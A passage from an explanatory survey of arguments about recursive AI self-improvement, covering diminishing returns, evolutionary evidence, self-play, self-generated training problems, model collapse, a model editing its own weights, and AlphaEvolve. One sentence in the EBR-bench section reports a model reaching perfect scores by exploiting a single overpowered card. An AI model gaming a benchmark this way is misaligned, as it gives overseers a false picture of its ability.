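Naam also cited companies, which he described as entities with vastly more than human intelligence that already work on improving themselves. Intel employs tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next generation. But the time its chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* explains that such loops often fail to accelerate because each improvement saves too little to pay for the next. If a company with manufacturing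 costs of $10 million a year spends $5 million on making production 3 per cent more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and takes more than 16 years to get its money back.

Intel is useful evidence that a feedback loop need not explode, but an imperfect model of an AI that redesigns itself. Better chips gave Intel's engineers faster tools but did not make the engineers, who were the slow part of the loop, any more intelligent.

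### Chess ratings and transistors

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar argument from chess in January 2018, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent of the points in their games. For over 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line, although computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

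Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that a machine's rate of progress was proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Doubling its intelligence from 1,000 to 2,000 units would then speed up progress by only 10 per cent. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this very plausible but didn't claim to know it was true.

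A change of scale can turn any straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse. When readers raised this objection, Felten answered in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that Elo was the natural scale for chess because officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Intelligence has no such official scale. Chalmers had already noted that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't.

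But changing the scale can't change when a system reaches a particular level. Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year, and by 2016 the top program was rated 476 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. Gwern calculates that it would score about 94 per cent against Carlsen at that peak and win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear progress was enough for superhuman chess, so Felten's argument is also stronger against an explosion than against superintelligence.

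Chess has a ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. Felten cited research that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3600, and estimated that AlphaZero, at about 3500, would score 36 per cent against a perfect opponent. Designing AI presumably has limits too, but no one has a similar estimate of how far above human level they are.

Thorstad collected evidence of the same pattern in other fields. Neil Thompson and colleagues surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in each, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad thought few readers would believe.

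Research also seems to become less productive over time. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad compares research with fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so cleverer fishermen would catch more, but the remaining fish would still be harder to catch.

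A single slow step can also limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. The same limit applies to a research programme that still has to wait for factories, energy or new materials.

These are good reasons to expect each unit of research to achieve less over time. They are weaker evidence about the speed of self-improvement, because the amount of research could also grow. Transistor counts kept growing exponentially for decades despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity, because companies spent more on research. In the worked example, the square law likewise gives slow or fast progress depending on how much effort the AI adds.

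Thorstad argues mainly against the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a much stronger claim than that self-improvement could lead to superintelligence. The history of population is a good warning against assuming such growth will last. In 1960, a famous model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion and growing more slowly. But Thorstad admits that falling research productivity may not severely threaten progress that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. A series of such steps could be a slower route to superintelligence.

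### Hard problems with good approximate answers

Protein folding, which both Naam and Thorstad used as an example, shows a weakness in these arguments. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from known structures and did not simulate the physics exactly. Determining those structures had taken a great deal of laboratory work, but learning from them avoided most of the computation that had made the problem look intractable.

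Gwern makes this point more generally. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Its most discouraging results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, which is extremely hard to do exactly for every possible list. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Similarly, an AI doesn't need to find a perfect design for its successor, as long as the design improves on its own.

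Gwern also objects that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed. An AI might respond to harder problems by using more computers, as people have responded to harder research by hiring more researchers. Even if extra ability improves results only slightly, the improvement can matter a great deal. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year can become a billionaire.

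The animal kingdom shows similar diminishing returns. A mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but it would be hard to argue that it is 284 times as intelligent. A human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still came to control most of the planet. So gains can diminish and still have very large consequences. The comparison doesn't show whether the next improvement will be achievable with the resources available, and Gwern doesn't estimate this.

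Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, accepted Naam's case against a very fast explosion and added another reason for it. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test, each taking 12 hours to train and check. If it can test only one at a time, testing them all takes 1.4 years. But Hertling expected hardware to become 100 times cheaper every decade, so twenty years later the same AI would need only one computer, or could run 10,000 times faster. A large population of fast AIs could transform the world without any of them becoming more intelligent.

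That rate of hardware progress now looks too optimistic, and speed is not the same as intelligence. But the ability to copy AI systems is an advantage over human research. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, include this advantage in *Rebooting the Singularity*, their reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, which needs very fast growth, from a weak version, which needs much less. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections.

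They also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate. By default, the model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. One objection is that a thousand copies of one researcher would accomplish less than a thousand different people, because the copies share training and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replies that copies can retrain and work on different tasks. Every copy is also as good as the original, whereas a company that hires more people has to accept less talented candidates.

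Both sides are probably right about different kinds of work. A thousand copies could run a thousand separate experiments, but they might all miss the same good idea. If AI research depends mainly on rare new ideas, adding copies will help much less than it does in the model.

### What human evolution suggests

The strongest claims that gains in intelligence get harder imply that each step towards human intelligence should have been much harder than the last. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that human evolution shows no sign of this.

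He compared self-improvement with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons still doubled every two minutes. The equivalent question for an AI is whether each improvement allows at least as much further improvement.

Yudkowsky used the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, as evidence that each gain in intelligence need not be much harder than the last. In his rough figures, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second period should have been much longer. Since these species are arbitrary markers, he also looked at brain sizes and signs of abilities such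 as tool use. As far as he could tell, brain size and these abilities increased at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's supply. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, a more efficient brain should have evolved to be smaller and do the same work with less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He added that if later improvements had been much harder, other species should have had time to catch up with the leader.

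This evidence would be much weaker if natural selection for intelligence had become stronger. Yudkowsky accepted that it probably had, because success among hominids came to depend more on intelligence, but he doubted that this could hide a large rise in difficulty. When a mutation is useful only in combination with another, selection can't strongly favour it until the other is common. This limits how much an increase in selection pressure can speed up the evolution of complex parts. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, and a human brain still looks much like a larger chimpanzee brain.

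Yudkowsky reasoned that if steady selection from outside produced steady gains, a mind that used its own growing intelligence to improve itself should improve at an accelerating rate. Intelligence does grow exponentially if the total work done is proportional to the level reached and the rate of work is proportional to current intelligence.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different explanation of the record. He argued that evolution had hardly selected the ancestors of chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology or pass on knowledge. When it started to favour these abilities in humans, many easy improvements were available, so progress was fast for a while. AI developers already select for useful abilities, so they may not get the same sudden gains. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson similarly credited much of humans' progress to culture, which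 let people build on what others had learned. An AI trained on human writing already has much of that benefit and can't gain it again.

These objections seriously weaken the inference from hominids to an intelligence explosion. Brain size and stone tools are also poor measures of intelligence, and nobody knows how much stronger selection became. But the record is still good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that each steady gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. A better-organised brain, four times as large, was enough to reach human intelligence. The record is much weaker evidence about the difficulty of gains above the human level, because it includes nothing more intelligent than humans.

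### Bacteria that keep improving

Bacteria provide much better data on how the gains from natural selection change over time. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study, started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into a fresh solution containing a little sugar, which allows about six or seven generations of growth. They regularly freeze samples so they can make modern bacteria compete with their ancestors.

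Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed the first 50,000 generations in 2013. Fitness here means how fast the bacteria grow in direct competition. They were roughly 30 per cent fitter than their ancestors after 2,000 generations, but only about 70 per cent fitter after 50,000. The gains had slowed, and the question was whether they were approaching a limit.

The researchers compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law, which becomes flatter but has no maximum. The power law fitted the data better. When they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the remaining 30,000 quite accurately, while the other curve predicted too little improvement. Even in a very simple environment, the bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations. This doesn't prove that improvement can continue forever, since physics must limit how fast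 a bacterium can divide.

Artem Kaznatcheev (2019) offered an explanation based on complexity theory. He proved that on some fitness landscapes natural selection can't quickly reach even a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness, though biologists had usually assumed it could. Even when there is only one peak and every uphill path leads to it, a population that always takes the best available mutation may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of genes.

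On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak in a feasible time, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. Kaznatcheev also proved that on such hard landscapes, the advantage of the best nearby mutations has to shrink more slowly than exponentially, in the way Lenski's power law suggests. A finite landscape can therefore provide improvements for longer than any population will exist.

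This result supports both sides of the argument. Each gain may be harder than the last, and a perfect design may never be reached, but improvements need not run out. Kaznatcheev proved that hard landscapes exist, but did not prove that the landscape of possible minds is one of them. The result also isn't evidence of an explosion, because bacteria on a power-law curve improve more and more slowly.

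The bacteria can even improve their own method of search in at least one respect, by mutating more often. Half of the 12 populations evolved much higher mutation rates, some about a hundred times the original. These populations adapted only somewhat faster than the others, because most of the additional mutations were useless or harmful.

Evolution has changed its own mechanisms in much larger ways. Sexual reproduction combines useful mutations from different parents, and mate choice can favour healthier offspring. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that even mutation rates and mate choice are subject to evolution, yet there has been no "biological singularity". This is a fair reason not to assume that every self-improving process must explode.

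But natural selection improves its own way of searching only very indirectly. It favours a mechanism mainly for its effect on survival and reproduction, and rarely for helping descendants to evolve faster. Each test also takes a generation, however good the mechanism is. An AI could deliberately look for better ways of searching and try many in a day. Evolution eventually produced people, who could also search deliberately for better methods, and human technology has since changed far faster than any genome.

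### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics claim more generally that no search method can be better than random guessing, based on the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform the same when averaged, with equal weight, over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

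For example, suppose each of the 100-bit strings can score 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways to assign the scores, and in almost all of them the scores are random noise, so testing a million strings gives no information about the rest. A clever method that does better than random search on some assignments does worse by the same total amount on others, including those where following good scores leads away from better ones.

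The no-free-lunch theorems show that a search can beat random guessing only if it suits the structure of its problem. No single method is therefore best for all conceivable problems, and a system can't become better at everything by rewriting its search procedure. This is an objection to the idea that self-improvement can work without assumptions about the world.

But the theorems don't show that evolution or intelligence is useless in practice, because real problems are not a random selection from all possible assignments. Similar designs usually perform similarly, and the same physical laws apply everywhere, so a method that uses these regularities can do far better than chance. Human researchers do better than guessing even though the theorems apply to them too, so the theorems give no reason to expect a limit near the human level.

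In 2005 Wolpert and Macready showed that the no-free-lunch theorems can fail when candidates play against each other to produce a champion. In such problems, some methods of choosing opponents and picking the winner are better than others, even averaged over all possible games.

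## Self-play and training on a model's own output, 2016–2026

Like Sims's competing creatures, a program that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, first learned from records of human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used no human games and started with random parameters and only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero is the clearest case of a simple loop leading from random play to superhuman skill.

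AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search plays out possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high p, lead to promising positions, or have rarely been tried. The share of the search spent on each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's original probabilities because looking ahead exposes mistakes, such as a capture that loses the queen two moves later.

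AlphaZero picks moves for both players using π until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term brings the prediction closer to the real result, the second brings the network's guesses closer to the choices of the search, and the third discourages very large parameters. The next games use the updated network, so the same amount of searching starts from better guesses and finds better moves. At first the predictions are meaningless, and only the ends of games provide reliable information. The network can learn to judge positions near the end, and the search can then use those judgements in earlier positions.

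AlphaZero keeps training a single network through self-play, with no population of candidates. An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, replaced its player only when a new one won 55 per cent of the games between them, but AlphaZero dropped even that test.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had won in 2016. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games. One chip would need more than two years to generate as many games as 5,000 did in four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

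These games were more convenient for self-play than most problems outside games. Their rules were exact, so a simulated game was as good as a real one. The computer could play as many games as its chips allowed, without using up materials or breaking equipment, and every game had a clear result. Silver and colleagues used one design to master three very different games, which *Learning to Play* (2026) calls surprising. They trained a separate network for each game, so skill at one game did not carry over to another.

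### Language models that set their own problems

Unlike games, most questions people ask a language model have no fixed rules for judging the answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by using programming problems, whose answers can be checked by running code. A single model both writes the problems and solves them. Each problem is based on a program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. In the last case, it is shown only half of the examples, and its program must also work on the rest.

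Python runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times, and later tests the answers. The model earns a reward for each correct answer, and also for setting problems of the right difficulty. If a fraction s of its attempts at a problem succeed, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − s, or zero if all or none succeed. A problem that the model solves one time in ten therefore earns 0.9. POET similarly rejected courses that were too easy or too hard for its walkers.

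A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the extra training used only code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On the kinds of problems used in training, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

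The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Unlike AlphaZero, which started with no human data, the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and the method seems to depend on that. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1, which was much weaker at mathematics, its average score rose by only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points it gained from ordinary training on human-written problems.

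Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the Python check as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them, and rewarded the Challenger for problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The *R-Zero* project page gives these average scores on reasoning tests:

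| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.1 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 34.5 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 38.7 |

The first round produced 95 per cent of the smaller model's total gain and 81 per cent of the larger one's. The smaller model also gained 3.7 points from problems written by an untrained Challenger. This looks more like bringing out abilities the model already had than the start of sustained improvement.

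When a question has two possible answers, majority voting improves accuracy only if each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong. If the Solver makes 11 independent attempts, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. With a 40 per cent chance per attempt, that falls to 25 per cent. The Challenger targets problems on which the Solver's attempts tend to disagree, where voting helps least. VentureBeat reported that 79 per cent of the answers chosen by vote were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the problems became harder.

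Other systems of this kind have levelled off too. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching for information, using only questions that the system had written. Both models peaked within about 50 steps of training. In the second round the smaller one improved slightly and the larger one got slightly worse, and further rounds added little or nothing. Better designs can delay the plateau. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports improvement for more than 250 steps, compared with the 45 that R-Zero's Solver trained for, but that is still far fewer than AlphaZero's 700,000.

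### Why checking has to be easier than solving

These loops can improve a model only if their checker recognises good answers more reliably than the model produces them. A model that solves a hard problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. If the checker can pick out the correct attempt, the model can train on it and should succeed more often next time.

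A simple formula shows how good the checker has to be. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the accepted answers, the ratio of correct to wrong is

p/(1 − p) × a/b.

If 1 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts all of those but only one in a thousand of the wrong ones, 91 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in twenty, the share falls to 17 per cent. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share stays at 1 per cent, and training on the accepted answers does not teach the model which answers are correct.

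Harder problems need more accurate checkers. If only one attempt in a million is correct, a checker that passes just one wrong answer in a thousand will still accept about a thousand wrong answers for every correct one. This is a serious problem for any attempt to reach superintelligence in this way, because good answers are rare at the limit of a system's ability. Some fields avoid it because they have an exact checker. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, and a computer can check the prime factors of a large number in an instant by multiplying them, though finding them may take it centuries. But judging whether a research plan is good can be as hard as writing one.

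A model that checks its own work tends to have the same blind spots that led to its mistakes, so a and b may be almost equal for its most common errors. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improvement methods, note that models that correct themselves without outside help sometimes make their answers worse, but that reliable error detection can help.

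A perfect checker is no use if every attempt fails, because all the attempts then get the same score. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, tested a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the better of several answers, lowered its accuracy from 4.0 to 2.1 per cent. Their method has the model divide each problem into smaller goals that can be checked separately, and combines parts of different attempts. It produced consistent gains on tasks where standard training failed. Avida's designers solved the same problem by choosing simpler functions to reward as intermediate steps, whereas a model that writes its own intermediate tests may get them wrong.

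### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own output can get steadily worse if nothing checks that output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 paper. One model learns from human text and writes new text, a second model learns only from that text and writes more, and so on. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses a version of this loop in which a model writes 50,000 passages, researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on them, and that copy writes the next 50,000.

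When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. This happens in a very simple model that only copies the frequency of each word in its training text. A word with a frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a 1,000-word sample. A model trained on a sample without the word will never use it, so no later model can learn it. The frequencies of the surviving words also change at random, a process population geneticists call genetic drift. If each model is trained on N words, the chance that two randomly chosen words differ falls on average to 1 − 1/N of its previous value in each generation.

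Real training uses such large samples that chance alone would take a very long time to do much damage. But models also copy their data imperfectly, and people often set them to favour their most likely outputs, so each generation's output can be noticeably less varied than the last. Eventually the text becomes repetitive and no longer resembles the original human writing.

Fresh human data prevents this. If a tenth of each generation's training text is original human writing, a lost word can return in any generation, and the average word frequencies move a tenth of the way back to their original values each time. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) lists mixing in real data among the remedies researchers are studying. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding each round's output to all the earlier data, instead of replacing that data, can also be enough.

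These remedies only preserve what the model learned from people, whereas filtering the model's output can take it further. AlphaZero trained on nothing but its own games and did not collapse, because the rules determined the result of every game and search corrected the network's choices. Absolute Zero uses Python to check its model's answers. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to doubt loops without an evaluator, but not a general objection to training on a model's own output.

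But filtering for correct answers doesn't guarantee varied problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) attributes the early plateaus of Absolute Zero and R-Zero partly to this lack of variety. Because a model's knowledge is fixed, the problems it invents tend to become increasingly familiar. Without outside guidance, it also reinforces its own mistakes. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system that answers questions about images of the Earth, offers some support for this explanation. Its gains nearly stopped after six rounds on the same questions, but continued when the researchers doubled the number of questions at each stage. Those questions came from an existing data set, so the system kept improving only with questions supplied from outside.

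### Can a closed system learn anything new?

A more general argument holds that a closed system can't get out more than people put in. It has a real theorem behind it, the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for the facts about the world, D for the data a model starts with, and M for any later model computed from D without further observations. Then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of self-training can increase a model's total information about the world. Some people conclude that self-training can't make a model more capable either.

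Chess shows why this doesn't follow. The rules fit on a few pages and determine the best moves in every position, so in the theorem's sense they already contain everything about perfect play. Someone who has just learned the rules still plays badly, because nobody can work out their consequences for every possible position. *Learning to Play* puts the number of positions at about 10⁴⁷. AlphaZero gained its ability by computing a tiny but useful part of those consequences and storing the results in a form it could use quickly. It discovered the 12 most popular human openings without seeing a human game.

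The argument therefore limits the information a closed system can gain but not how skilled it can become. Such a system could in principle become superhuman at mathematics or programming, where the rules determine what is correct. It could also draw conclusions from human writing that no human has drawn. But if its data didn't settle whether a new drug is safe, it would need to run experiments to find out, and it would then no longer be closed. A self-improving system would therefore probably have to observe the world at some point to reach superintelligence.

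Language models seem to reach a practical limit much earlier. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a model can run out of things to learn from the problems it creates for itself. Further training then behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these loops, a training algorithm written by people changes the weights. In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues had a language model make the changes itself (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). Unlike agents that edit their scaffolds, it changed the neural network, without using gradients. Evolution strategies also avoid gradients, but they change weights at random, whereas this model had to decide what to change and test the result.

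The model was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. In each session, it received its graded answers to practice math problems and could run code to read and change its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited and unedited versions or examine their internal activity. When the model proposed an edit, the system tested it once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

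In eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, to about 64 per cent. It only increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer that has it. That setting affects how the network carries information forward through a text. The main visible effect was that fewer answers reached the length limit before they were finished. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. The gain seems to come mostly from helping the model finish its answers rather than from better mathematics.

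The eight sessions were also closer to eight separate attempts than to eight rounds of recursive self-improvement. Each began with the original weights, and the unedited model made every edit. The researchers used the latest edit it had submitted across the eight sessions.

Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model broke itself with random changes and then withdrew them. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they gave each smaller model only one session on its own weights. The largest model also failed to find an improvement when it worked with the same answer length as the others, although it withdrew its edit. It succeeded after the researchers shortened the answers in its tests,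 which let it run more tests.

The difference between larger and smaller models is more convincing in a second experiment. Researchers overwrote part of one layer in a copy of each model with noise, and the model had to repair the copy. The largest model found the damaged part by looking for unusually large weights, and limited their size. This raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33 per cent; it had been 58.5 per cent before the damage. The smaller models repaired nothing. The largest model also altered 19 undamaged parts, and without those changes the accuracy would have reached 55 per cent.

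### Learning from repeated games

People improve at a task by repeating it. Epoch AI tested whether AI systems do too by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, in a test called EBR-bench. The weights stayed fixed, so the systems could learn only by taking notes and keeping summaries of earlier play. Epoch AI reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) that the leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below an expert human, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. They also kept choosing similar decks, even though the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst.

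That result is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores above the median human on average. The October update adds that the model got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

A high score may come from skill that a model already had, so Epoch AI measures learning separately. It compares the better of the last two games in a run of ten with the better of two games played without practice. In July this difference was zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it, and other leading models completed two or three more. But extending the run from ten games to 18 added little. According to an outside audit, the way the test handles notes and summaries might hide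 some of the models' ability to learn. The audit also found that the models often failed to correct contradictions in their notes.

Models can learn much faster in smaller games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. It turned what it observed into logical rules and used its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. A self-improvement loop would need to keep such discoveries and build on them over thousands of tasks, and the contradictory notes in EBR-bench suggest that this is still difficult.

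## Language models as the source of variation, 2022–2026

Random changes usually break a program, which is one reason evolved programs stayed small. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, used a language model to propose the changes instead. The model had learned from programmers' edits on the code-sharing site GitHub and the short messages describing them. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", it writes an edit that a programmer might have made. The rest of the evolutionary search works as before.

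"Evolution through Large Models" (2022) compared random mutation with a language model on a short function that should report whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd. The function had up to five bugs, and the paper measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. If a random change had a one in 20 chance of fixing each bug, for example, it would fix all five about once in 3.2 million tries. The language model, which had only 300 million parameters, could fix all five at once. Four of the bugs were the same kind, and adding more of these hardly affected its success rate.

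Informed changes can therefore cross gaps in a fitness landscape that would stop a random search, at least where the model has learned something relevant. Lehman and colleagues also evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots, a task the model had never seen. They started with one mediocre design and used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into niches by their features and keeps the best in each. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working robots. A new model trained on these examples could then design a robot to suit a given terrain. The search thus created training data for a field that had none, and a self-improving system would need to do this repeatedly.

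An ordinary code model can produce new variants of programs without special training. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes a method that puts several parent programs in the prompt and treats whatever the model writes next as their child.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied evolutionary search with a language model to open problems in mathematics. It used a small language model and millions of samples to evolve a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. Larger models did not improve its results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced FunSearch's successor, describes FunSearch as the first case in which functions written by a language model helped to discover new, provably correct knowledge about an open scientific problem.

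### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole files of several hundred lines, in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator that gives each version one or more scores.
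2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores in a prompt, adds any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers, and asks a language model for an improvement.
4. The model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of the existing code and its replacement.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. It can start with easy tests so that it wastes little time on bad programs.
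6. It stores the program and its scores in the database, and the loop repeats.

AlphaEvolve's database has to preserve some variety as well as the best programs, so it combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", which are populations that evolve mostly separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposes many edits quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro proposes fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of FunSearch's millions, so the evaluator can use around 100 hours of computing time on each candidate.

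### Results on open problems

The usual way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they worked only in a special two-element arithmetic or could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. The new method uses 2 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's for 4-by-4 matrices, and the reduction compounds with recursion, reaching about 12 per cent for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

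AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a standard program that uses gradients to search for such methods. The improvements took 15 mutations. The evaluator scored each program on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and on how many of its runs reached that number. A more reliable program therefore scored higher even before it broke a record, so the search could progress gradually. The improved programs beat the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes.

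Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that maximises or minimises some quantity. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Many of the solutions it matched may already be the best possible. The improvements were usually small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

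These are real discoveries, and no one had to tell the system how to make them. But they come from problems where a computer can measure even a tiny improvement exactly, which is the best case for evolutionary search.

### Speeding up its own training

AlphaEvolve also improved the systems that train and run its own language models. Gemini's training uses a kernel, a low-level routine for AI chips, to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the kernel's work, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused. Both gains are credible because the engineers checked the kernel on held-out input sizes and measured the recovered capacity after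 introducing the rule across all of Google's machines.

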